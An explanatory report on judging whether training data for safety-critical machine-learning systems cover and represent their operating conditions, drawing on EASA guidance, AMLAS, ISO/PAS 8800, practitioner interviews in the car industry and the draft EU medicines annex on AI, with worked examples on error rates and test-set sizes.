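# Whether training data represent a system's operating conditions: who should judge, and how it is checked

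## What it means for data to represent operating conditions

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Engineers use it, or propose to use it, for safety-critical tasks (those where an error can injure people), such as detecting pedestrians from a car, guiding an aircraft to a runway, or finding damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. Such a system is approved for a stated set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), which might be daytime driving on motorways in good weather. Because the system's behaviour comes from data, approval depends partly on judging whether the data cover the ODD and whether they do so in suitable proportions. These are separate requirements, and nobody can judge either from the data alone.

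### How a learned system depends on its examples

Each component in a conventional design has a written specification of what it must do. For a learned component, a set of training examples takes the place of that specification, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so the specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on the component responding sensibly to inputs that fall between its examples.

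A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. It takes in an example, such as a photograph, and produces an output, such as "pedestrian". A loss function measures how far the output is from the label a person gave the photograph, and the learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the values to reduce the average loss over all the examples. Because the algorithm reduces an average, the mix of examples affects what the model learns. If 90 per cent of the photographs show dry daylight, a small improvement on those can outweigh much worse results on a handful of night photographs. According to the National Academies, learning reaches a low overall error rate partly by giving up accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. This becomes a problem when the rare cases become common, as when a hospital with many rural patients or military veterans installs an imaging system trained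 on a university hospital's patients.

Engineers divide their data into three sets. They train the model on the training set. They use the validation set to compare versions of the model and tune its hyper-parameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate performance on data that had no influence on the model. These definitions come from *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose second issue the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the other two sets. It also warns that a developer who tries to improve the model after a disappointing test may need a new test set, since the old one may have influenced the model. The concept paper is guidance,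 not law. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency has since opened a formal proposal to consultation and planned a second for 2026.

A separate test set exposes over-fitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. According to *Sufficiency of training data*, from the York-based Centre for Assuring Autonomy, developers should show that performance does not fall significantly from the training data to the test data. This check is useful, but it cannot reveal gaps that the two sets share. If a developer randomly splits one delivery of photographs into three sets, and the delivery has no photographs of wet nights, the model is neither trained nor tested on them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based landing,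 puts such inputs in a separate category because they lie inside the ODD but outside the distribution of the training data, where the model may be more fragile.

### From operating conditions to cells

The term operational design domain (ODD) began in the car industry. In EASA's version, an ODD consists of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution, plus the dependencies between them. An operating parameter is one measurable dimension of the conditions, such as altitude, rainfall or distance to another aircraft. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the parameters by whether they arise in the environment (air temperature, dust, brightness), in the operation of the aircraft (altitude, speed, pitch) or in the health of the system (a failed sensor, a damaged control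 surface).

Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned component for take-off, described by two parameters. Altitude ranges from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, and speed ranges from zero to Mach 0.4, or 0.4 times the speed of sound. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the designers either meant to exclude them or missed a requirement. No amount of data from lighter aircraft would show which. The description also omits air temperature. In warmer air the same aircraft flies at a lower Mach number, and the model then receives an input that looks normal but is wrong for the situation. Kaakai and colleagues expect engineers to discover such omissions in testing, in a review of the operational design domain (ODD) or from experience in service.

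To count how much data falls in each part of an ODD, engineers divide each parameter into ranges or categories, called bins. A combination of bins from different parameters, such as rain at night, is called a cell. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), a method for estimating the reliability of learned components, divides rain, wind and time of day into two values each, which gives eight cells. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) does the same with weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, which gives 32. Ten parameters with five ranges each would give 9,765,625 cells, and few projects could fill them all.

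Coarser cells reduce the number needed but hide differences within each cell. A cell marked "rain", for example, includes both drizzle and downpour. Herd and colleagues assume that the probability of failure stays roughly constant within a cell, which is reasonable only if the boundaries fall where performance changes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that standards for road vehicles leave these boundaries to more specialised standards or, where none exist, to expert judgement. Images add a further difficulty because parameters such as brightness and time of day describe little of what a photograph contains, and EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background.

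Some cells should be empty. The take-off grid has a corner for an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, but no airport has a runway at that height. Other cells are empty because data are scarce. Designers can legitimately respond by narrowing the ODD, provided that something else in the system handles the conditions they exclude. In the same illustration, they have too few take-offs from below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above.

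### Completeness and representativeness

EASA defines a dataset as complete if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain (ODD), and as representative if its key characteristics are distributed similarly to those of the inputs in the intended application. Coverage is sufficient if it meets the data requirements, which are written statements of what a dataset must contain that the developer sets before accepting any data. Completeness therefore depends on how much data each relevant cell of the ODD holds, and representativeness on the proportions between cells.

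A dataset can be complete or representative without being both. Suppose an operational design domain has four cells and the data requirements call for 500 images in each. A dataset with 2,500 images per cell is complete, but it is not representative if one of the cells makes up half of all operation. A dataset of 100 images in the same proportions as operation would be representative but far from complete.

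To check the proportions in a dataset, engineers compare it with a target distribution, which gives a stated frequency for each operating condition. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) places the definition of these targets before any assessment of representativeness. Statistical measures can then quantify the mismatch between the data and the targets. The operational design domain (ODD) alone may not supply the target frequencies, because a system may be fit for conditions it seldom meets. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore distinguish the ODD from the conditions a vehicle will actually encounter, and compare the data with the overlap of the two.

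Training and testing can call for different targets. If wet nights make up 1 per cent of driving, a faithful sample of 10,000 images contains 100 of them, perhaps too few to learn from and certainly too few to have much effect on the average error. Developers may then deliberately collect extra wet nights. The National Academies favour an approach of this kind, in which engineers divide the operation into scenarios, which are described courses of events such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing. They then shape the training data to reach the accuracy each scenario needs. A scenario in which an error would do severe harm gets a lower permitted error rate than its frequency alone would justify.

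An estimate of the failure rate is a forecast of how often the system will fail in service, and for that purpose each condition must count for as much as it will count in service. If $w_c$ is the share of operation that falls in cell $c$, and $e_c$ the error rate there, the overall rate is

$$E = \sum_c w_c\, e_c .$$

Testers can estimate the overall error rate in operation by drawing the test set in operational proportions. They can also test more heavily in the rare cells (combinations of conditions) and weight each cell's error rate by its share of operation. The second method gives steadier figures for dangerous conditions, because most images in a proportional sample show easy ones. Herd and colleagues weight their cells this way and also report the separate rates, since a single global figure can hide a weakness in heavy rain. Even within one cell, the calculation relies on assumptions.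 In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) treat each case as a draw from a stable pattern of operation within a fixed cell, such as urban roads by day in the dry. They admit that this is approximate at best, because a vehicle's successive decisions depend on one another.

Performance requirements also depend on how the operating conditions are defined. A limit of two errors in a hundred is definite only once someone has specified the conditions from which the hundred cases are drawn. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore calls for sampling from a well-defined and validated operational design domain (ODD).

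There is some disagreement over whether training data must match the proportions found in operation. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) holds that training data, too, must be statistically balanced, like the sample for a national census survey, or systematic distortions will follow. EASA likewise wants the training, validation and test datasets all to be complete and representative. Distortion is a real concern, since a model that saw a pedestrian in half of its training images may report pedestrians too readily on empty roads. But EASA asks for sampling "according to the right distribution", which seems to allow developers to plan for more wet nights in the training data than occur in operation. Developers can also correct a model's confidence after training with a small calibration set, which the National Academies stress should follow the conditions of deployment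 as closely as possible. Unplanned proportions are harder to defend than deliberate ones, but a developer who deliberately over-represents a condition still needs to know how often it occurs in operation.

### An invented example

Suppose a manufacturer buys 10,000 images for a camera system that detects obstacles. All figures here are invented. The ODD has two parameters, weather and light, each with two values, which gives four cells. The last two columns show how many percentage points each cell adds to the overall error rate, first in the supplier's mix of images and then in operation.

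| Cell | Images | Share of images | Share of operation | Error rate | Points, supplier's mix | Points, operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 9,000 | 90% | 50% | 1% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Wet day | 900 | 9% | 20% | 2% | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Dry night | 100 | 1% | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Wet night | 0 | 0% | 10% | 30% | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | | **1.18** | **5.90** |

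The same model has an error rate of 1.18 per cent on the mix of conditions in the supplier's data and 5.9 per cent in operation, five times as high. Half of the operational errors come from wet nights, for which the supplier delivered no data.

Reweighting fixes only part of this problem. A tester who has only these images but knows the operational shares can weight the three cells that contain data and estimate an error rate of about 3.2 per cent for the conditions they cover. The 30 per cent rate for wet nights is an assumption of the example, and no one could measure it from these images. The dry-night rate is also uncertain, because ten errors in 100 images are compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 18 per cent. That range alone moves the operational total by more than two percentage points.

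Checking one parameter at a time would also miss the most serious gap, which is that the delivery contains no images of wet nights. It has 900 wet images and 100 night images, so rain and darkness would each appear to be covered. A table of all four combinations would show the gap, but not whether it matters. A second customer might run its vehicles only by day, in dry conditions nine times out of ten. Its expected error rate would be 1.1 per cent, so the supplier's figure of 1.18 per cent would be a fair estimate, and the lack of wet night images would be as harmless as the missing runway at 15,000 feet. The two customers should reach opposite verdicts on identical datasets because their operating conditions differ.

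How often each condition occurs in operation is itself uncertain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues write that these frequencies can come from records of past operation, published traffic and weather statistics, or rough estimates from specialists, which an analyst turns into probabilities. EASA considers getting reliable information about these distributions one of the major difficulties in judging completeness, and expects it to take extensive expert work in most cases. Errors in the frequencies change the expected error rate. If wet nights make up 5 per cent of operation instead of 10, and dry days 55 instead of 50, the expected error rate drops from 5.9 to 4.45 per cent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues add that the operational frequencies and the dataset often come from the same limited recordings, so the two may agree and both be wrong.

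### Who collects, who judges and who answers

The supplier in the example may have done everything the contract required. It is the data collector, the person or firm that records, buys, selects or labels the data, and it can say how many images it took and in what weather. A domain expert, someone who knows the operation and its hazards, such as a pilot, a railway engineer or a process specialist, should judge whether wet nights matter. The manufacturer is the accountable organisation, which must answer to a regulator for the system and its data, whoever collected the data or advised on them. In other cases this may be an applicant or a provider. One firm may fill all three roles, but each role needs different knowledge and can fail in a different way. A collector can miscount, an expert can misjudge how often it rains at night, and an accountable organisation can neglect to ask. The National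 Academies propose a further safeguard inside the developing organisation, a separate verification team that writes its own data requirements and collects its own data. If several teams independently arrive at much the same list of requirements, that is some evidence that the list is right.

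## Car makers and data suppliers: who knows which conditions matter

In the car industry, the data for a camera system may pass through several companies before anyone trains a model on them. A car maker orders the system from a supplier, one firm drives the roads to record data, and another labels the recordings, for example by drawing a box around each pedestrian. The people who know where the finished car will drive may never speak to the people who chose the recording routes. Interviews published between 2023 and 2025 describe how developers cope with this. They support part of the argument that a domain expert, rather than the data collector, should judge whether a dataset fits the system's operating conditions.

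### What developers told interviewers

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people who work on machine-learning models for critical systems. Two were academics, and the others came from five companies: a car maker, a developer of automated driving, a telecommunications firm, a maker of industrial cameras and a small deep-learning firm. The interviewers asked about training data and runtime monitors, which are programs that check a model in operation and flag unreliable results.

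Two researchers conducted each interview, marked the relevant passages independently and compared their results. They presented their themes to a focus group of 13 researchers, three of whom were also interviewees. Two other researchers then matched the interviewees' statements to the themes, to reduce the risk that the interviewers would confirm their own impressions. The team sorted 117 statements about training data and 77 about monitors into 17 challenges.

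Four interviewees reported a lack of guidelines for selecting training data. Selection often followed "grown habits" that nobody had documented. Six said that requirements for variety or criteria for completeness were missing. One did not know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another had agreed to collect data in varying weather and wondered what that meant. Three said the design domain itself was unclear, which leaves a developer with nothing to derive data requirements from. The lack of a measure of variety also affected monitors meant to pick out useful new data, because they need some definition of what is missing.

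Five interviewees found no suitable guidance in the safety standards their companies used. The main standard, ISO 26262, gives acceptable failure rates for hardware but relies on a prescribed development process for software. According to one interviewee, it did not cover whether data are representative. This complaint is now dated, because in December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a specification with a full clause on data.

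Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems were, and the companies' contact persons proposed the candidates for interview. None of the five companies was in the business of collecting or labelling data, so the study records only the customers' side. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) partly fills that gap. It reports seven interview sessions with 19 people from three car makers, a supplier and a labelling company. In a later workshop, 25 practitioners voted on the most important challenges in specifying data. Data selection came first, but only one vote ahead of data variation, with 46 votes cast in total.

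Participants in the group interviews also described how they requested data. One participant's team wrote documents specifying the quantity and distribution of the data. Another participant worked with an outside company that did the driving and recording. A third received customer requirements as broad as never missing a pedestrian, and had to break them down into something feasible for each component. Such a requirement doesn't specify which pedestrians the system must detect, at what distance or in what light.

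One participant said purchasing managers would ideally write a specification, send it to five vendors and pick the cheapest, but that this is impossible for this kind of software. This is partly because nobody fully knows the operational design domain at the start. Developers find conditions that trigger failures, restrict the function to exclude them, and repeat until the remaining ones are acceptable. Heyn and colleagues conclude that a data specification can only emerge through iteration. Developers can still follow the rule that data requirements should exist before anyone accepts the data if they fix the requirements for each delivery and revise them before the next.

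More recent evidence comes from 19 interviews with 20 people at six companies and four research organisations in 2024 and 2025. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) used the interviews in two papers. *RE for AI in Practice* studies the instructions that annotators (the people who label data) receive, and *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* classifies labelling errors. Both papers list the same participants, so they count as one body of evidence. The complaints had changed little. Gaps in the coverage of rare or ambiguous cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews, and one participant said that most datasets show sunny conditions, so models struggle in rain or at night.

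### The argument for the domain expert

The conditions a system will meet in service lie outside the dataset. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, illustrates this with a camera system that must detect stop signs. Safety analysts decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. To turn this into a limit for each sign, they also need to know how many signs the car will pass. If they accept $m$ misses per 1,000 miles and expect $n$ signs, the permitted probability of missing any one sign is

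$$p = \frac{m}{n}.$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that they accept 0.1 misses per 1,000 miles. The system may then miss at most 0.5 per cent of stop signs on roads with 20 signs per 1,000 miles, and 0.05 per cent on roads with 200. A developer can count the signs in a set of photographs, but that count depends on where somebody chose to drive, so it doesn't give $n$. This part of the argument follows from the definition of a target distribution and doesn't depend on interviews, but practitioners do accept it. A participant in the group interviews of Heyn and colleagues said that deciding where to collect data requires an understanding of where the function will be used.

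A data collector knows how it acquired the data, but it often does not know how frequently a condition will occur in the customer's operation. The interviews support this only indirectly, because the relevant accounts concern labelling rather than recording. A researcher told Saeeda and colleagues that car makers' requirements may reach annotators incomplete or altered. Another interviewee reported that annotators say they could do better work if they knew what the labels were for. In one project, the list of object categories came from the United States and did not include trams, which someone who knew European streets would probably have noticed. An exception to the claim is a firm that records from cars already running the same service on the same roads. It has a sample of the target distribution and may know the frequencies better than anyone at the car maker.

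Which conditions deserve data depends on severity as well as frequency. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, use the usual definition of risk as exposure (how often something happens) multiplied by severity (how much harm it does). An event that occurs once in 10,000 trips and does 100 units of harm therefore carries the same risk as one that occurs once in 100 trips and does one unit. A dataset that matched how often events occur in operation would contain a hundredth as many examples of the rarer event as of the more common one. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, had already proposed that coverage should depend on risk.

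To apply that rule, someone has to know what an error would lead to on the road. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, compare two misreadings of a 40 mph sign. Reading it as 30 matters less than reading it as 70, although each counts as one error. A collector who sees only images and labels cannot tell which is worse. This is the strongest reason for involving a domain expert, and it rests more on safety engineering than on the interviews. In the interviews, developers often could not say how much data each condition needs.

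The weakest part of the argument concerns money. A collector paid by the number of hours or images delivered has little reason to mention what is missing, since reporting gaps may delay acceptance and payment. The nearest evidence is again about labelling. Saeeda and colleagues report that annotators often skip rare or ambiguous cases to meet quotas. One interviewee said that a manual check of 10 per cent of the labels had shrunk to 5 per cent, and another suggested bonuses for quality so that people would stop rushing the difficult cases. A recording firm under similar pressure might plausibly choose easy motorway miles over waiting for fog, but these interviews do not establish that. A collector who hopes for another order may instead have an incentive to report gaps, since each one can be presented as a reason for another drive. The car maker's own expert may also be under pressure to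 approve a dataset before a launch date.

The argument is fairly strong even without the point about pay. Judging whether data cover the right conditions in the right proportions requires information about how the system will be used and what hazards it faces, and a data collector usually lacks both. But on this argument the judge should be whoever has that information, whatever their job title, so an experienced driver who has never seen the system's hazard analysis would not qualify.

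### What only the collector knows

The strongest reply is that a domain expert who receives a finished dataset does not know what it consists of. Only the collector knows how the sensors were set up, which recordings it excluded and which failed. Any of these can change the judgment of whether the data represent the operating conditions.

The position of the camera is a simple example. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a camera may be oriented differently on the collecting vehicle than on the vehicle in service. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the supplier Bosch, add that a different camera or a different way of processing its images can also create a mismatch between development and operational data. A table of weather and time of day would not show any of these differences. Timing also matters when there are several sensors. An interviewee explained to Saeeda and colleagues that if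 a camera and a laser scanner are not synchronized, the same object appears in two places.

Failed recordings are harder to detect because they leave no trace in the delivered data. Suppose a firm records 1,000 clips in rain, and its camera produces unusable images in the 200 heaviest downpours. The firm discards those clips and delivers the other 800, all labelled "rain". The data requirements call for 500, so an expert who counts the clips finds more than enough. Yet the dataset contains none of the rain in which the camera is most likely to fail. Discarding the unusable images seemed reasonable, but it removed evidence about the operating conditions.

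The number of images can also mislead. Successive frames from one drive are almost identical, so 1,000 of them may contain little more information than a handful. Abrecht and colleagues warn that such frames can also end up in both the training and test data, which makes the test unreliable. An expert needs the collector's drive records to see either problem.

Experts can also overlook conditions that matter to a sensor but hardly matter to a person, because a driver's experience covers what makes driving difficult for people. Abrecht and colleagues list sensor noise, changes in illumination and sensor ageing among the things that can degrade a network's performance, and a driver might not notice any of them. People who handle the data every day sometimes find such omissions first. According to Saeeda and colleagues, teams frequently revise their labelling requirements after annotators meet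 cases that the requirements did not cover. In one case, it was unclear whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. But what annotators learn does not reliably get back to those teams. In the study of labelling errors, the completeness problems that interviewees mentioned most often were selection bias and the lack of a feedback loop.

Most of this reply is correct, and it shows that the domain expert cannot simply inspect the delivered files and sign. It does not make the collector the better judge, because the collector's facts only describe the dataset, and somebody still has to compare it with the operation and its hazards. A sensible division of the work would require the collector to hand over the sensor set-up, the exclusion rules and a list of failed recordings, and would give the domain expert a sensor engineer to help interpret them. The contract may have to require this.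 One interviewee in the study by Heyn and colleagues could not see inside a learned component because the supplier did not want to reveal the details, and a data supplier might be just as protective of its methods.

### How AMLAS divides the work

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The first version, from February 2021, has six stages, and data management is the third. Before that stage, developers analyse the hazards of the whole system and translate them into safety requirements for the model, so the hazards shape the data requirements from the start.

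Hawkins and colleagues sort data requirements into four kinds. The table gives an example of each, mostly from their guidance for road vehicles. The last column applies the argument above to the examples and is not part of AMLAS.

| Kind | What it governs | Example requirement | Who probably has the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How closely the data must match the intended operation | Every image comes from a camera position representative of the one on the vehicle | Data collector and sensor engineer |
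| Completeness | Which conditions the data must reach | Images come from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight on rural roads and under urban street lights | Domain expert |
| Accuracy | How correct the data and their labels must be | Labels give each pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the road | Safety engineer and labelling firm |
| Balance | How the samples divide between groups or conditions | A model that predicts kidney failure learns from a stated balance of female and male patients | Domain expert, here a clinician |

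The example for balance is a medical model by the AI company DeepMind. Its training data were 93.6 per cent male, although hospitals would use it for both sexes. Hawkins and colleagues argue that the developers should have written a requirement for gender balance. Balance differs from representativeness, because it can mean equal numbers of every type of road sign even where some are much more common. Choosing between them again takes knowledge of the operating conditions.

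Developers then write a report that must explain why data meeting the data requirements would be sufficient to build a model that satisfies the safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues expect this to involve expert review and statistical analysis. During collection, the team also keeps a data generation log of its decisions about gathering the data, processing them and adding artificial examples. For example, if the team collected data with a vehicle other than the intended one, it must record in the log why the data are still valid. Most of what only the collector knows could go into this log if the team treats exclusions and failed recordings as decisions worth recording.

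Validation is a separate activity, in which developers check the finished datasets against the requirements and justify any discrepancy. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that must recognise 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of occlusion (how much of the sign something else hides). This makes

$$43 \times 7 \times 7 \times 8 = 16{,}856$$

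combinations. A systematic check might find that the data contain no 40 mph sign in light rain, early in the morning, with half the sign hidden. Developers then have to explain why the remaining gaps are acceptable. A program can list the empty cells. Explaining why one of them is harmless requires someone who knows the roads and the consequences of a missed sign.

The same applies when a developer reuses existing data. In another of their examples, a public collection of pedestrian videos has extensive labels and a wide range of poses, but it covers few types of road crossing. Developers may use it, but they may need to justify why such a narrow range of crossings is relevant to where the vehicle will operate.

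Validation against written requirements cannot reveal a condition that the requirements omit. If nobody wrote "trams" into the specification, a dataset without trams passes. The main protection is the justification report, which is only as good as the people who review it. AMLAS offers some further protection through its verification data, a third dataset alongside those for development and internal testing. The people who gather it look for realistic ways to make the model fail, especially difficult combinations of conditions, and the developers do not see it. This resembles the separate verification team that the National Academies propose. For the rest of the data stage, though, Hawkins and colleagues are firmer about separating the activities than about having different people do them. One team could apparently write the data requirements, justify them and validate the data, in which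 case a mistaken belief about the operation would pass through all three steps.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for car makers

ISO has since answered the complaint about standards with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. Its clause on data describes a dataset life cycle that runs from safety analysis through requirements, design, implementation, verification and validation to maintenance. The sequence is similar to the data stage of AMLAS, but adds a safety analysis of the dataset at the start and maintenance at the end. The similarity is not independent support for either document, because Richard Hawkins, the lead author of AMLAS, belongs to the British committee that mirrors ISO's work in this area and also wrote the stop-sign example to demonstrate ISO/PAS 8800.

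In that example, Hawkins describes the inputs to the system in two ways. The semantic description is an ODD specification, which covers the environment in which the vehicle must operate safely. The syntactic description covers properties of the sensor data, such as image size and resolution. A domain expert can contribute most to the semantic description, and a collector or sensor engineer to the syntactic one. Hawkins expects developers to refine both as the design progresses, which fits what practitioners said about discovering the ODD along the way.

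The outline of ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify whether a car maker or its supplier is responsible for a dataset. The headings of its data clause name activities but do not assign them to a profession or a company. A participant in the group interviews of Heyn and colleagues had no doubt that the buyer must be able to show due diligence, because it was "not good enough to just believe what our supplier says". In the participant's view, the buyer would have to find out what data the supplier had used and keep enough evidence to defend the system in court.

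## Medicines manufacturing: a draft rule that names the responsible expert

European medicines regulators have proposed a rule that is more specific than the car industry's documents about who is responsible. The proposal would add an annex on artificial intelligence, Annex 22, to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules that companies follow when they make medicines. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, an inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international association of medicines inspectorates. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, and the text was still a draft in early November 2026.

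PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A model must have stopped learning before use and must give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, companies should not use large language models in these applications.

Parts of the draft go back to a two-page list of inspection questions written by Ib Alstrup of the Danish Medicines Agency, who later became rapporteur of the group drafting the annex. In *Questions to critical GxP AI/ML applications*, Alstrup (2021) asked how a company had made sure that its test data represent real data and cover differences in personnel, processes and equipment. Alstrup also asked who had taken part in each phase, but not who should have. The draft partly fills this gap by including a "process subject matter expert", a domain expert who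 knows the manufacturing process.

### What the expert answers for

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a camera to reject cracked tablets at two sites. The details and figures in this example are invented. Site A lights the tablets evenly from all sides. Site B lights them from one side, so a hairline crack that runs in the direction of the light casts almost no shadow. An outside supplier trains the camera's model, mostly on images from site A.

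Under clause 3.1, the manufacturer needs a detailed description of what the model is for. The description includes the input data and "all common and rare variations", which together make up the input sample space. This is close to an operational design domain, but without stated frequencies. For the camera, the description would cover both kinds of lighting, cracks in every direction, dusty tablets, and tablets with a chipped edge but no crack. It would also identify possible faulty inputs, such as images taken through a smeared lens.

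The process expert is responsible for the adequacy of this description. An engineer who runs the tablet press might know that hairline cracks become more common at high speed, which a supplier who received a box of sample tablets could not know. Somebody must also approve the description before acceptance testing starts, but the clause does not name the approver. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari writes that the expert must approve it, which is a natural reading but goes further than the wording.

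The manufacturer then divides the input sample space into subgroups where applicable (3.2). These subgroups serve as cells, and the draft's examples of what can define them include the site, the equipment, and the type and severity of defects. With two sites and three kinds of tablet (sound, hairline crack, wide crack), the camera's inputs fall into six subgroups.

Bhandari describes a case in which a split by site would have helped. A client had built a tool that read reports of manufacturing problems and proposed a risk rating for the quality team to approve. It rated every report from one site medium or low, although some of the events deserved a high rating. The tool's training data came from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and the tool scored events low when it did not find words such as "sterile". Each rating had looked plausible to the person approving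 it, and reviewers noticed the error only when they compared several months of results by site. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, without figures. It is still a useful warning about human review, because the draft allows a manufacturer to test a model less when a person makes the final decision, if the manufacturer monitors that person's performance (3.3).

The expert is also responsible for defining the acceptance criteria, the results the model must reach in the test (4.2). These may differ between subgroups, but the manufacturer may not set them below what the existing process already achieves (4.3). If human inspectors catch 95 per cent of hairline cracks at each site, the camera must catch at least 95 per cent. The manufacturer therefore has to measure how well its inspectors do this first, for example by giving them tablets with known cracks. It also needs a limit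 on how many sound tablets the camera may reject, since a camera that rejected every tablet would catch every crack.

### Choosing the test data

Test data must be representative, include every subgroup, and reflect all common and rare variations within the intended use (5.1). The manufacturer must document its selection criteria and the reasons for them. Each subgroup must be large enough to calculate the test results "with adequate statistical confidence" (5.2), though the draft sets no confidence level.

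Suppose the test set has 400 tablets with hairline cracks from site A and 20 from site B. The camera catches 396 of the first group and 16 of the second. Its combined rate is 412 out of 420, or 98.1 per cent, which is well above the criterion. Reporting by subgroup reveals the failure at site B, where the camera catches only 80 per cent of the cracked tablets.

Even a perfect score at site B would prove little, because a camera that catches only 90 per cent of cracks in the long run would still catch all 20 about one time in eight. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is above 95 per cent, a tester who sees no misses needs $n$ cracked tablets, where

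$$0.95^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so } n \ge 59.$$

If the camera misses one, the number rises to 93. Cracked tablets may also be scarce. If one tablet in 2,000 at site B has a hairline crack, the manufacturer would have to look through about 118,000 tablets to find 59. It could crack some by hand, but someone would have to judge whether those cracks resemble the ones the press makes. The draft advises against generating test data and requires a full justification from anyone who does (5.6).

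These clauses cover completeness better than representativeness. The test data must be "representative", but the draft does not require a target distribution or any figure for how often each variation occurs. The manufacturer may therefore not know the overall catch rate in production, which would be 89.5 per cent instead of 98.1 if half of all hairline cracks occurred at site B. Setting a strict criterion for every subgroup reduces this risk, because a camera that reaches 95 per cent at both sites will reach 95 per cent in any mixture of the two. The criterion does not protect against differences within a subgroup, such as a batch in which most of the cracks run parallel to the light.

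The expert's responsibility stops short of the test data. The table lists the main tasks and the people to whom the draft assigns them.

| Task | Clause | Who the draft names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the intended use and all input variations | 3.1 | Process expert, responsible for adequacy |
| Define the acceptance criteria | 4.2 | Process expert, responsible |
| Develop the test plan, which refers to the test data | 7.2 | Process expert, involved |
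| Select the test data and explain the selection | 5.1 | Nobody |
| Justify any data left out | 5.5 | Nobody |
| Review the documentation, including a supplier's | 2.2 | The manufacturer |
| Monitor the inputs in use | 10.4 | Nobody |

The expert still has a strong indirect influence, because the test data must cover whatever the description contains. If the expert forgets to mention dusty tablets, a test set without them can pass. Even if the expert describes site B's lighting perfectly, a data scientist may pick 20 tablets whose cracks all run across the light, where they are easiest to see. The expert could notice this while helping with the test plan, but the draft does not require the expert to examine the tablets or approve the selection.

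The draft is stricter about excluding data. If someone removes the darkest images from site B as unusable, the manufacturer must document and fully justify the removal (5.5), so an inspector at least has a record to question.

### Keeping test data from the people who train the model

A developer who has seen the test images from site B can add similar images to the training data, or adjust the model until it handles those particular tablets. The test result will then overstate how well the camera performs on new tablets. Comparing the training and test files would not reveal this, because it can happen without any test file entering the training set.

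The draft therefore has rules for both data and staff. The manufacturer may collect the test data after training or split them from a common pool before training. If it splits a pool, the developers must never have had access to the test part, and the manufacturer must restrict and log access to that part and keep no other copies (6.2). It must also record when and how many times it uses the data for testing (6.3). A separate clause covers physical objects (6.4). If the supplier photographs a cracked tablet under site A's lights for training, the manufacturer should not normally photograph the same tablet under site B's lights for the final test, because the model may have learned that particular crack.

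Clause 6.5 extends the separation to staff. People who have had access to the test data must not take part in training or validating the same model (validation here includes tuning it during development). If an organisation is too small for this, a person who might have seen the test data may work on training and validation only when paired with a colleague who has not. The colleague can object if that person suddenly asks for more images of dusty tablets, but cannot know what the person remembers. Pairing is therefore weaker than full separation, though better than relying on one person's discretion.

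This rule may also apply to the process expert. Clause 2.1 calls for close cooperation between process experts, data scientists and others during both training and testing, and clause 5.3 suggests that several experts might independently verify the test labels. An expert who has labelled site B's test tablets would fall under the staff rule and could advise on training only when paired with a colleague. A manufacturer with one tablet specialist would have to decide early whether it needs that person more for training or for labelling test data.

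### Suppliers, training data and changes in use

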